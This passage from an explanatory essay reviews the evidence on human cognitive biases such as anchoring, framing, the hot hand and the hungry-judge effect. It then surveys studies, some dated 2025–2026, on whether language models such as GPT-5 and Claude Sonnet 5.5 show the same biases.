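The conjunction fallacy is therefore an error, though how often people make it depends heavily on the question. It isn't limited to students. In a 1983 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. A government that planned around the more detailed story might prepare for the wrong crisis, but this harm is a guess, since the forecasters were only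 filling in a questionnaire.

### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans believe that someone who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this belief with 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots each. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

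Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that the test was skewed against the players. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
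| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the six shares is 2.5/6, or 5/12, about 42%. Heads is still as likely as tails after a head, since four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The average is below one half because every sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but has no more weight than THT, which contributes one tail.

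Gilovich and his colleagues had also calculated each player's shooting percentages after runs of hits and misses, then averaged the results across players. With this method, a player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance of making each one would appear, on average, to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias, the average advantage after a run of hits rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. A 13-point advantage is about the gap between the median three-point shooter in the NBA and the best one.

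Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) are more cautious in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*. After allowing for the number of players tested, they could consistently rule out chance for only one of the 26, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They calculate that the existing experiments are too small to detect hot hands of a realistic size. They also found no measure of people's beliefs that researchers could compare directly with the players' real streaks.

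The original conclusion that the hot hand is an illusion has been overturned. Fans may still overestimate how strong the effect is, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Wason's cards

The psychologist Peter Wason showed students four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they had to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Only five of the first 128 students got it right, and 46% chose the A and the 4 (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021, *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*).

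In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that these students were searching for information sensibly. In their view, people treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world in general and choose the cards from which they are likely to learn the most about it.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten ate oysters and 50 fell ill. A doctor thinks two explanations are equally likely: the oysters made everyone who ate them ill, or they had nothing to do with the illness. The doctor can question one person. The last column gives the expected information in bits, where one bit would settle which explanation is right.

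| Person questioned | Matching card | Question | "Yes" if the rule is true | "Yes" if there is no link | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate oysters | A | Were you ill? | 100% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Was ill | 4 | Did you eat oysters? | 20% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Was well | 7 | Did you eat oysters? | 0% | 1% | 0.005 |
| Ate no oysters | K | Were you ill? | 4% | 5% | 0.0004 |

Only an oyster eater who stayed healthy, or a well person who said they had eaten oysters, could prove the rule false. But so few people ate oysters that a well person would almost certainly say no, and the doctor would learn almost nothing. Asking an ill person is a much better choice, which matches students' preference for the 4 over the 7. This reasoning depends on Oaksford and Chater's assumption that eating oysters and falling ill are both rare.

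Their account is hard to apply to Wason's task because his rule was about four cards on a table. Some of his students turned over the 7, found an A, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to turn it, which is hard to defend as a search for information. But people do much better when the cards show something familiar, such as letters that may have too little postage. Researchers still dispute whether the usual choice is an error, and the puzzle is poor evidence that people check rules badly in ordinary life.

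### Anchoring

Anchoring, the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 results and puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. If a high and a low anchor moved two groups' estimates that far apart, about 80% of the high-anchor group would give estimates above the low-anchor group's average. The effect remained large after a correction for journals' preference for publishing positive results.

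But the effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people merely happened to see it, or when they had an incentive to be accurate. The wheel experiment is therefore an unusually striking example of a fairly weak kind of anchoring. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, anchoring was stronger when the anchor was more extreme and when participants had to keep something else in mind.

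Anchors in real life are seldom random. A house's asking price tells a buyer something about its value, so a buyer who moves towards it may be right to do so. Random anchors are a cleaner test of error because they carry no such information. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before recommending a sentence for a fictional shoplifter. They recommended about eight months on average after a high roll and five after a low one. The wider evidence suggests that random numbers usually have a smaller effect than this. Anchoring is an error when the number is irrelevant, but how much harm it does outside the laboratory is largely unmeasured.

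### Framing and loss aversion

The mammogram problem is a belief task, which tests what people think is true or likely. Evidence for framing and loss aversion usually comes from preference tasks, which test what people choose or value. Preference tasks often have no right answer, so researchers look for inconsistent choices.

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One option would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most participants (72%) chose the certain option. When another group read the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22% chose that option. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people and again found a clear effect, though at about 0.6 standard deviations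 it was roughly half the original size.

Gigerenzer replies that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, instead of that 10% die, may be hinting that the patient should have it, and it is intelligent to take the hint. This argument defends the patient well, but it is weaker for the participants in the disease problem, who had no adviser whose hints they could trust. The framing effect is real, but whether it is an error depends on where the wording came from.

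Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails. Kahneman and Tversky made loss aversion central to their theory of choice, but Gigerenzer quotes a 2018 review by David Gal and Derek Rucker, who concluded that losses are not, on balance, "any more impactful than gains". However, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates and found that losses weighed about twice as much as gains on average.

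Researchers still dispute whether people are generally loss averse and whether loss aversion is a mistake. Even if Brown and colleagues are right, disliking losses may be a preference rather than an error. But it becomes expensive when someone judges many small risks one at a time. A person who is offered the coin toss above 100 times and refuses every time gives up an expected $2,500 to avoid a 2% chance of losing money overall.

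### Overconfidence

In a typical test of overconfidence, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are. Collins reports that people who are 100% sure are right about 80% of the time, and people who are 80% sure are right about 65% of the time. But when Gigerenzer asked participants how many of 50 such questions they had got right, the overconfidence disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this in 1996, and added that people's estimates of their total score are usually too low.

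Random error may also produce some apparent overconfidence. Suppose a woman's stated confidence is right on average but drifts up and down by chance. Many of the answers she gives with complete confidence will be ones where it drifted up, so she will be right about them less often than she said. Gigerenzer uses the same reasoning against a well-known claim that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Researchers found that pattern when they predicted the estimates from the true numbers, but found the reverse when they predicted the true numbers from the estimates. But random error can't explain why average confidence would exceed average accuracy.

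Evidence of overconfidence in professionals' forecasts is harder to dismiss. In a study published in 2013, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American finance executives for a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

Overconfident investors may also trade too much. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied about 66,000 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Barber and Odean attributed this gap to overconfidence, although they did not measure the investors' confidence. Overconfidence about quiz questions is disputed, but giving estimates with ranges that are too narrow is still an error, and probably an expensive one.

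### Does inconsistency cost anything?

Gigerenzer's claim that incoherence has seldom been shown to harm anyone rests on a literature search he did with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig. They looked for people who had been exploited because of their circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, for example, might pay a dollar for each swap and end up with the original drink and three dollars less. Gigerenzer reports that in more than 100 studies of circular preferences, they found no one who could be exploited continually in this way.

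A review of more than 1,000 studies examined preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The reversals and their costs largely disappeared once people received financial feedback or others began to exploit the reversals. The review also found little evidence of harm in hundreds of studies of framing.

Gigerenzer accepts that this does not prove inconsistency is harmless. A study in which students answer hypothetical questions for an hour could hardly have detected effects on their wealth or lifespan. The result about feedback is more informative, but many professionals get very little feedback. For example, a judge who wrongly refuses asylum may never learn what happened to the applicant.

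His claim holds up fairly well for pure inconsistency. It is much weaker for biases in general, because a doctor can consistently overestimate patients' risk and order needless biopsies. Studies of professionals at work test the claim more directly.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

The gambler's fallacy is to expect a tail after three heads in a row, although the chance is still one half. Even Gigerenzer calls this a true fallacy. He defends only a related intuition, that three heads followed by a tail are more likely to appear somewhere in 20 flips than four heads in a row. The chances are about 75% and 50%, because runs of four heads can overlap and so tend to cluster in fewer sequences.

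In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for the fallacy in three professions. Someone who thinks good cases rarely come in a row will expect a weak case after a strong one, and may therefore judge a doubtful case as weak.

American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 2% of decisions would have gone the other way if the cases had been heard in a different order. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and judges take them in the order of filing, so an alternation of strong and weak cases is unlikely to explain the pattern. We can't tell from the records which decisions were wrong, but a strong claim from the previous applicant doesn't make the next applicant's claim weaker.

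In a field experiment in India, loan officers reviewed files in random order, and the experimenters had a record of which loans were good. Among officers who received flat pay and approved a moderate share of loans, a tendency to decide the opposite way from the previous file reversed up to 9% of decisions. This tendency was much weaker when officers earned more for being accurate. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after another strike, for pitches in exactly the same place, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

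Chen and colleagues consider several other explanations. The effect was at least as strong after calls that were obvious and correct, which suggests that umpires were not making up to a team for a harsh call. Judges' decisions depended on whether the latest applicant had succeeded, whereas a judge with a private quota would care about how many recent applicants had. The researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks worse after an excellent one, but that would also be an error.

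These results are the best evidence here against the view that biases are harmless in practice. They also show that the harm from a real bias can be modest. The order of cases left about 98% of asylum decisions unchanged, though the harm to an applicant in the other 2% can be as serious as deportation. The effect pushes some decisions towards approval and others towards rejection, so in the error formula it adds mainly to noise. Experience reduced the effect among judges and loan officers, and spending more time on each file also reduced it among loan officers. This suggests that there are remedies short of replacing the people who decide.

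### Parole decisions before and after meals

A much larger effect made headlines in 2011, and advocates of AI in the courts still cite it. Shai Danziger and two co-authors analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners whose cases came first in a session succeeded about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the board broke for a snack or lunch. The researchers suggested that judges tire and choose the easier option of leaving a prisoner where he is. Nearly half of the rulings the researchers counted as rejections were postponements.

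The size of the hungry judge effect is a reason to doubt it. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converts it to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Lakens (2017) compares it to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres. He argues that if hunger affected people that strongly, there would be minor chaos every day before lunch, and people would avoid scheduling surgery then.

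The cases were also not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline remained when they accounted for lawyers, but they did not report whether it was as steep.

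Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who grants 36% of requests and won't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones would still fit. Out of 100 waiting cases, the judge could still hear about four favourable and 29 unfavourable ones, a success rate of about 13%. The judge leaves the longer cases until after the break, which raises the success rate at the start of the next session.

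The simulation requires someone to guess roughly how long the next case will take, but Danziger and his co-authors maintain that the judges knew no details in advance. When Glöckner ran the simulation without this foresight, the decline was only about 15 points, and it came from the original researchers' choice to drop the last 5% of cases in each session.

Better tests of tiredness have found little effect. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They compared nurses near the end of a shift with nurses who had just started, and calls before breaks with calls after them. If tiredness had the predicted effect, tired nurses would have rated cases as more urgent and relied more on their usual answer. In every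 main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect.

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found that Arkansas traffic courts dismissed fewer charges late in a session, but only at arraignments (short first hearings), not at trials. Tiredness may therefore affect some hurried decisions. The result from the Israeli parole boards, however, is no longer evidence that hunger decides who gets parole.

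## Whether language models show the same biases

Researchers asked ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whether a certain woman was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. As in the Linda problem, the second option can't be more likely. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT still chose it in 18 of 20 trials, while people chose it in 10 of 20.

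Later models make this mistake much less often, so the result is weak evidence about the systems people might use today. But other biases have not declined in the same way, and a model that passes a famous test may fail a reworded version.

### Belief tasks and preference tasks

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 16 classic psychology questions. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Ten questions were belief tasks, about what is true or likely, and six were preference tasks, about what to choose.

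On the belief tasks, newer and larger models gave more correct answers. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On the preference tasks, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four.

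A typical preference task comes from a 1979 article by Kahneman and Tversky. Someone receives $1,000, then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. In a second question, the person receives $2,000, then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people gamble. Yet in both questions, the certain option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000.

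Bini and colleagues count this switch as irrational because it violates expected utility theory, economists' usual standard of consistent choice. The switch involves no factual error, and a model that makes it may simply reflect what people want. But an investor has no reason to hand the decision to such a model, since the investor would have made the same switch without help.

The evidence on preferences is thin, because Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus differ on only one answer. Two tasks closer to finance show the same pattern, though. In one, the models saw 40 values of a series and forecast the next ones. Each value kept a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average, plus a random shock. If the share is 0.5 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast for the next value is 5 above. Someone who thinks the share is 0.8 will forecast 8 above. People tend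 to overestimate the share, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but larger models came close to the true share. In the other task, the models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models behaved more like people, because their investments depended more on which parts of the chart stood out visually.

Bini and colleagues also told the models to act as rational investors. This made the answers slightly more rational on both kinds of task, but adding further useful information to the instruction did not help.

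### What the large surveys counted

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested many more models, 45 in all, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, which were current in early 2025. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, generated variations of each, and collected 2.8 million responses. The answers fitted a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models and more detailed questions usually produced fewer such answers, but more detail strengthened one bias, the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that the situation may explain.

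These percentages depend on what Knipper and colleagues count as bias, and some of their examples are debatable. In one, a game offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. Many careful people would take the certain 100 coins, but they count that choice as a bias because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average.

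In another example, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues consider it biased to guess that the smartly dressed person is the therapist, because they regard both people as equally likely to be, but the clothes are evidence of who does which job. If half of electricians and 1% of therapists would wear overalls, the chance that only the electrician does so is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the chance that only the therapist does is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The guess is then right 99% of the time.

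Other examples are clear errors, such as a model putting Florida's population in the hundreds of thousands after reading that 130,000 people travelled on its highways. But a survey that mixes such errors with reasonable guesses can't show how often models make mistakes.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models. That could be true even if most of the 600 combinations of bias and model showed no bias. The paper first appeared in October 2024, so the models are now more than two years old.

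One of its tests shows that a human experiment can transfer poorly to a machine. Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Malberg and colleagues measure it by asking a model how likely an event is to happen to an unspecified person, and then to the model itself. Expecting fewer car accidents than other people may be too optimistic for a human driver, but it is accurate for a language model, which does not drive.

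### More biased than doctors

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier compared models with physicians. They wrote two versions of each of ten medical cases, with the same facts in both, and told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as each of 500 imaginary clinicians. In one case, 75% of the answers recommended lung cancer surgery when the text gave survival rates, but only 12% did when it gave death rates. That gap of 63 percentage points is nearly twice the 34 points that earlier studies had found among physicians.

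GPT-4 also judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly, and in none when the patient did well. It showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, which tested base rates, it calculated the chance of disease almost perfectly, which doctors often fail to do. This result fits the split between beliefs and preferences, although *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

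The 500 imaginary clinicians are much weaker evidence than 500 real ones would be, because one model produced all the answers and the clinicians' specialty and experience made no significant difference. Another model from 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction to people's. A hospital therefore couldn't have inferred one model's biases from the other's, or from its doctors' biases.

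### GPT-5 on election questions

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers asked Americans for 78 probabilities each, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. For *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) put the same questions to GPT-5, a model from August 2025. They ran it 553 times, each time giving it the age, gender, education and home state of a different participant and telling it to answer as that person.

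People rated two events together as more probable than at least one of the events alone in 58.5% of such judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. The worst form of this error, rating the combination as more probable than each event alone, made up 37% of people's errors but only 0.5% of GPT-5's.

The experiment probably understates what GPT-5 can do. To compare it with ordinary human judgment, Imannezhad and colleagues gave it the participants' instructions, which asked for first impressions. They let it see only its seven most recent answers, to imitate human memory. Even an excess of one percentage point counted as an error, and most of GPT-5's errors were small. On the other hand, the model had probably learned who won in 2020, although its instructions were to answer as if the result were unknown.

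GPT-5 had almost the same error rate, 18.7%, on questions with "or", where the mistake is to rate "Trump wins Michigan or Ohio" as less likely than "Trump wins Michigan". This is only partly new evidence, because a conjunction error leads to an "or" error if the model always makes the chances of opposite outcomes add up to 100%. For example, if such a model gives Biden a 55% chance of winning Michigan and a 60% chance of winning both states, it must give Trump a 45% chance of winning Michigan but only a 40% chance of winning at least one of the two. GPT-5's runs with more of one error nearly always had more of the other, whereas the two errors were almost unrelated in people.

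Following a problem's rules more closely isn't always better judgment. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models and a group of people on 11 tasks in which two causes can produce the same effect. Most models followed the stated rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention. If a problem lists only rain and a sprinkler as causes of a wet lawn, for example, a strict reasoner would say that the lawn can't be wet when neither has occurred, while someone less strict might consider that a garden hose could have wet it.

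### The same question asked twice

GPT-5's probabilities for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state added up to almost exactly 100%. Other recent models often fail this test when they can't see their earlier answer. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as one about a student taking an exam, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. Most of the models date from 2025 and early 2026. The score for each scenario, in percentage points, is

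skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Fourteen of the 16 models, including GPT-5.4 (10.0) and Gemini Pro 3.1 (4.2), had positive averages, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages, which they call pessimistic.

The positive scores show that most of the models were incoherent, because their probabilities for success and failure added up to more than 100%. The scores don't really measure optimism. Suppose half of all students pass the exam. A model that gives a 70% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing is too optimistic, but its skew is zero. A model that gives 60% for each favours neither outcome, but its skew of 20 would count as strongly optimistic.

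The incoherence appeared only when the models had to estimate a probability themselves, as most real forecasts require. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, every model repeated it.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested five of the models on the conjunction rule, and the models broke it in 0% to 10% of cases. They did worse on a less famous rule, that adding evidence for an outcome should never lower its probability. They broke that rule in 27% to 47% of cases.

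### Famous questions in new words

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have seen both the question and its answer in training. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested for this with Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of text, so that other software can act on the result. They collected the main set of responses between 30 September and 5 October 2026.

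Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 trials. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote a version with a different occupation and activist group, and Jev got it wrong in all 500 trials, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time; it was always right on 11 and always wrong on nine. On two versions, swapping the order of the two options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

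This shows that 500 correct answers to one question are evidence about that question only. It doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the original, since the versions also differed in other ways. New wording can also improve a model's answers. In a 2024 study, Chadimová and colleagues found fewer conjunction errors after replacing the words that trigger the stereotype with meaningless strings.

Some of Jev's biases also appeared in its probabilities more than in its choices. In the disease problem, far fewer people choose the certain option when they read about deaths instead of lives saved. Jev still chose it in 97% of trials, down from 100%, but the probability it assigned to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points on average. In a reworded version, the same change of frame lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the human pattern. Such shifts matter when software uses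 the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if its probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer stays the same.

Even when the questions are new, whether a model looks better than people can depend on which human experiment a researcher copies. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* that studies of models often borrow one particular kind of experiment from psychology, and that the kind of experiment affects how well people do. For instance, people make fewer conjunction errors when they give counts instead of percentages.

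### Why studies of anchoring disagree

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reviews the conflicting evidence on anchoring. In 2025, Huang and colleagues compared 11 models and found weaker anchoring in larger models and in those that reason step by step. Takenami and colleagues also found weaker anchoring in reasoning models, in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun reported in 2026 that stronger GPT models still anchored, even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

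Jhang ran a new test in October and November 2026. It covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The questions asked for factual quantities, and each model first saw a number that supposedly came from a random generator. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low one was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang measured the effect as

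anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. If the true value is 1,000, the anchors are 1,500 and 667, so the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one. Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, which implies that its estimates were about 2.2 times as high after a high anchor as after a low one (2.25^0.95). The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, which implies estimates only about 3% higher after a high anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

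Anchoring seems to fade as models become more capable, but this may be partly because stronger models already know the answers. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the true values that Jhang dropped the formal tests of anchoring for them. Someone who knows the height of the Eiffel Tower doesn't need an anchor to estimate it. This could explain some of the disagreement, since a stronger model would resist anchors on questions of fact but might still follow them on judgments that nobody can look up.

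Imperatrice and colleagues adapted for Jev an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice added up to 3 and 6.55 months when they added up to 9. The irrelevant dice total still affected the sentence, though the difference of 0.3 months is about an eighth of what the original experiment found.

### Defending models as people defend themselves

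Critics of the research on human bias often argue that the test is at fault. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that such defences work at least as well for language models.

His clearest example concerns availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because examples of it come easily to mind. In 2023, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to sort descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories. Four were kinds of statement about an interaction, and the fifth was "no interaction", which covered 85.2% of the dataset. Lin and Ng then replaced every medical term in the descriptions with "N/A". They expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time, since the descriptions no longer contained any information about the drugs. After the most training they gave it, GPT-3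 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, and they called the 52-point difference availability bias.

Thorstad replies that someone given a blank description should use the base rate. If the blank cases come from the same mix as the training cases, always answering "no interaction" is right 85.2% of the time, while choosing evenly among the five categories is right 20% of the time. If anything, GPT-3 relied on the base rate too little. Lin and Ng's standard also depends on an arbitrary choice of categories. If they had merged the four interaction categories into one, an unbiased model would have had to answer "no interaction" 50% of the time instead of 20%, for the same drugs.

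Their standard would even require the mistake people made about Dick, when they judged him equally likely to be an engineer or a lawyer regardless of how many of each were in the group.

Even with a sound estimate, the right decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A pharmacist with a blank description faces a 14.8% chance of an interaction. Checking the drugs is worthwhile if missing an interaction is more than 5.8 times as bad as making a needless check (85.2/14.8), which it often would be. So software that reports "no interaction" could be dangerous even when an interaction is unlikely.

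Thorstad also defends models against the charge of anchoring. In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt gave two programs that write computer code, Codex and CodeGen, a tempting but wrong solution before each problem. The programs solved fewer problems and often copied lines from the wrong solution. But many of the wrong solutions began with lines from the correct one, so they contained useful information, and users rarely supply code in order to mislead. To establish a bias, researchers would have to show that the programs relied on the supplied code more than was justified.

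The third case is Wason's card problem, in which Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind, often chose the card that could only confirm the rule, as people do. If Oaksford and Chater are right that people who choose this card are sensibly looking for information, the same defence applies to Chinchilla. Thorstad thinks the defence is stronger for Chinchilla in one respect, because a little extra training moved the model towards the logical answer, so it could evidently learn to interpret the problem either way.

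He also repeats a suggestion from the researchers who tested Chinchilla that if people and machines work in very different ways but show the same apparent bias, it is more likely to be good reasoning than a shared mistake. This argument would be more persuasive if the machines had not learned from human writing.

Thorstad doesn't claim that these defences excuse every bias. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the argument. In that version, Thorstad relied on a 2023 study by Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller and accepted that models show a real and undesirable framing effect in the disease problem. The later manuscript only lists framing among the biases that need further study. Some of Jev's errors are even harder to excuse, since no sensible reading of a question makes the order of the options relevant.

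The defences matter because the argument from human bias compares human judgment with a model's. Anyone who excuses a house buyer for using the asking price should also excuse a model for using the code it was given. If both count as biased, the buyer's bias is no reason to prefer the model.

### What remains in recent models

Base-rate neglect has faded most clearly, at least when a question states all the numbers. Jhang wrote new problems in which 1%, 10% or 30% of cases had some condition and a test with known error rates detected it. The models' answers were close to correct, and even Qwen3-8B did well. The problems were much harder when the same kind of information was hidden in a story. On four such stories, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was off by 11 percentage points on average, and Qwen3-8B by 30. Jhang did not give these stories to GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it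 is unclear how well they would do on a patient's notes, which seldom state a base rate.

Conjunction errors have become less common but have not disappeared. On Jhang's newly written descriptions of people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the higher-effort setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave combinations lower probabilities than their less likely parts on average, though an average can hide individual errors. Both models also rated the combinations 2 to 3 points higher, relative to those parts, when they judged each statement in a separate conversation instead of all together. As with success and failure in *OptimismBench*, a model's answers may be more coherent when they are all in the same conversation.

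Jhang found a slight reverse of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. When Jhang revealed an outcome and told the models to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave it a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing it. This does not yet show that models have overcome the bias GPT-4 showed in the medical cases, because there GPT-4 was asked to judge whether a treatment had been appropriate, not how likely an outcome was.

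Earlier studies found opposite results on whether language models prefer whatever is already in place. Malberg and colleagues found that models preferred change on average, while Horton and colleagues found that they preferred the status quo. Jhang found no effect in either direction, but told the models that the current option had been picked at random, which may have made it easy to ignore.

The evidence that a bias has faded is weakest for framing. Jev's probabilities still shifted with the frame in October 2026, and Bini and colleagues found that larger models became more human-like on preference tasks. Jhang's main tests did not describe the same outcomes as both gains and losses, or ask for choices between gambles or treatments, so they don't show whether the trend of 2023 and 2024 has continued in newer models.

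The gambler's fallacy among asylum judges depends on the order in which one judge hears cases. Jhang put every question to a model in a new conversation. A model that decides each asylum claim in a new conversation can't react to the previous applicant, because it has no record of one. If it worked through a day's claims in a single conversation, it would have that record, and a test with separate conversations couldn't show whether one decision affected the next.

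## Where models' biases come from, and errors people do not share

A language model's biases can come from the human writing it first learns to predict, from later training that rewards some answers over others, or from how it processes input. A model that learned a bias from people will tend to make mistakes on the same cases as they do, so replacing their judgment with the model's gains little. A bias that comes from how the model processes input may have no human counterpart, and a test designed for people can miss it.

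Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had only the first stage of training, praised their own group and disparaged others, as people often do. Only some of the models with further training did so. This suggests that models learn this bias from human text and that later training can weaken it.

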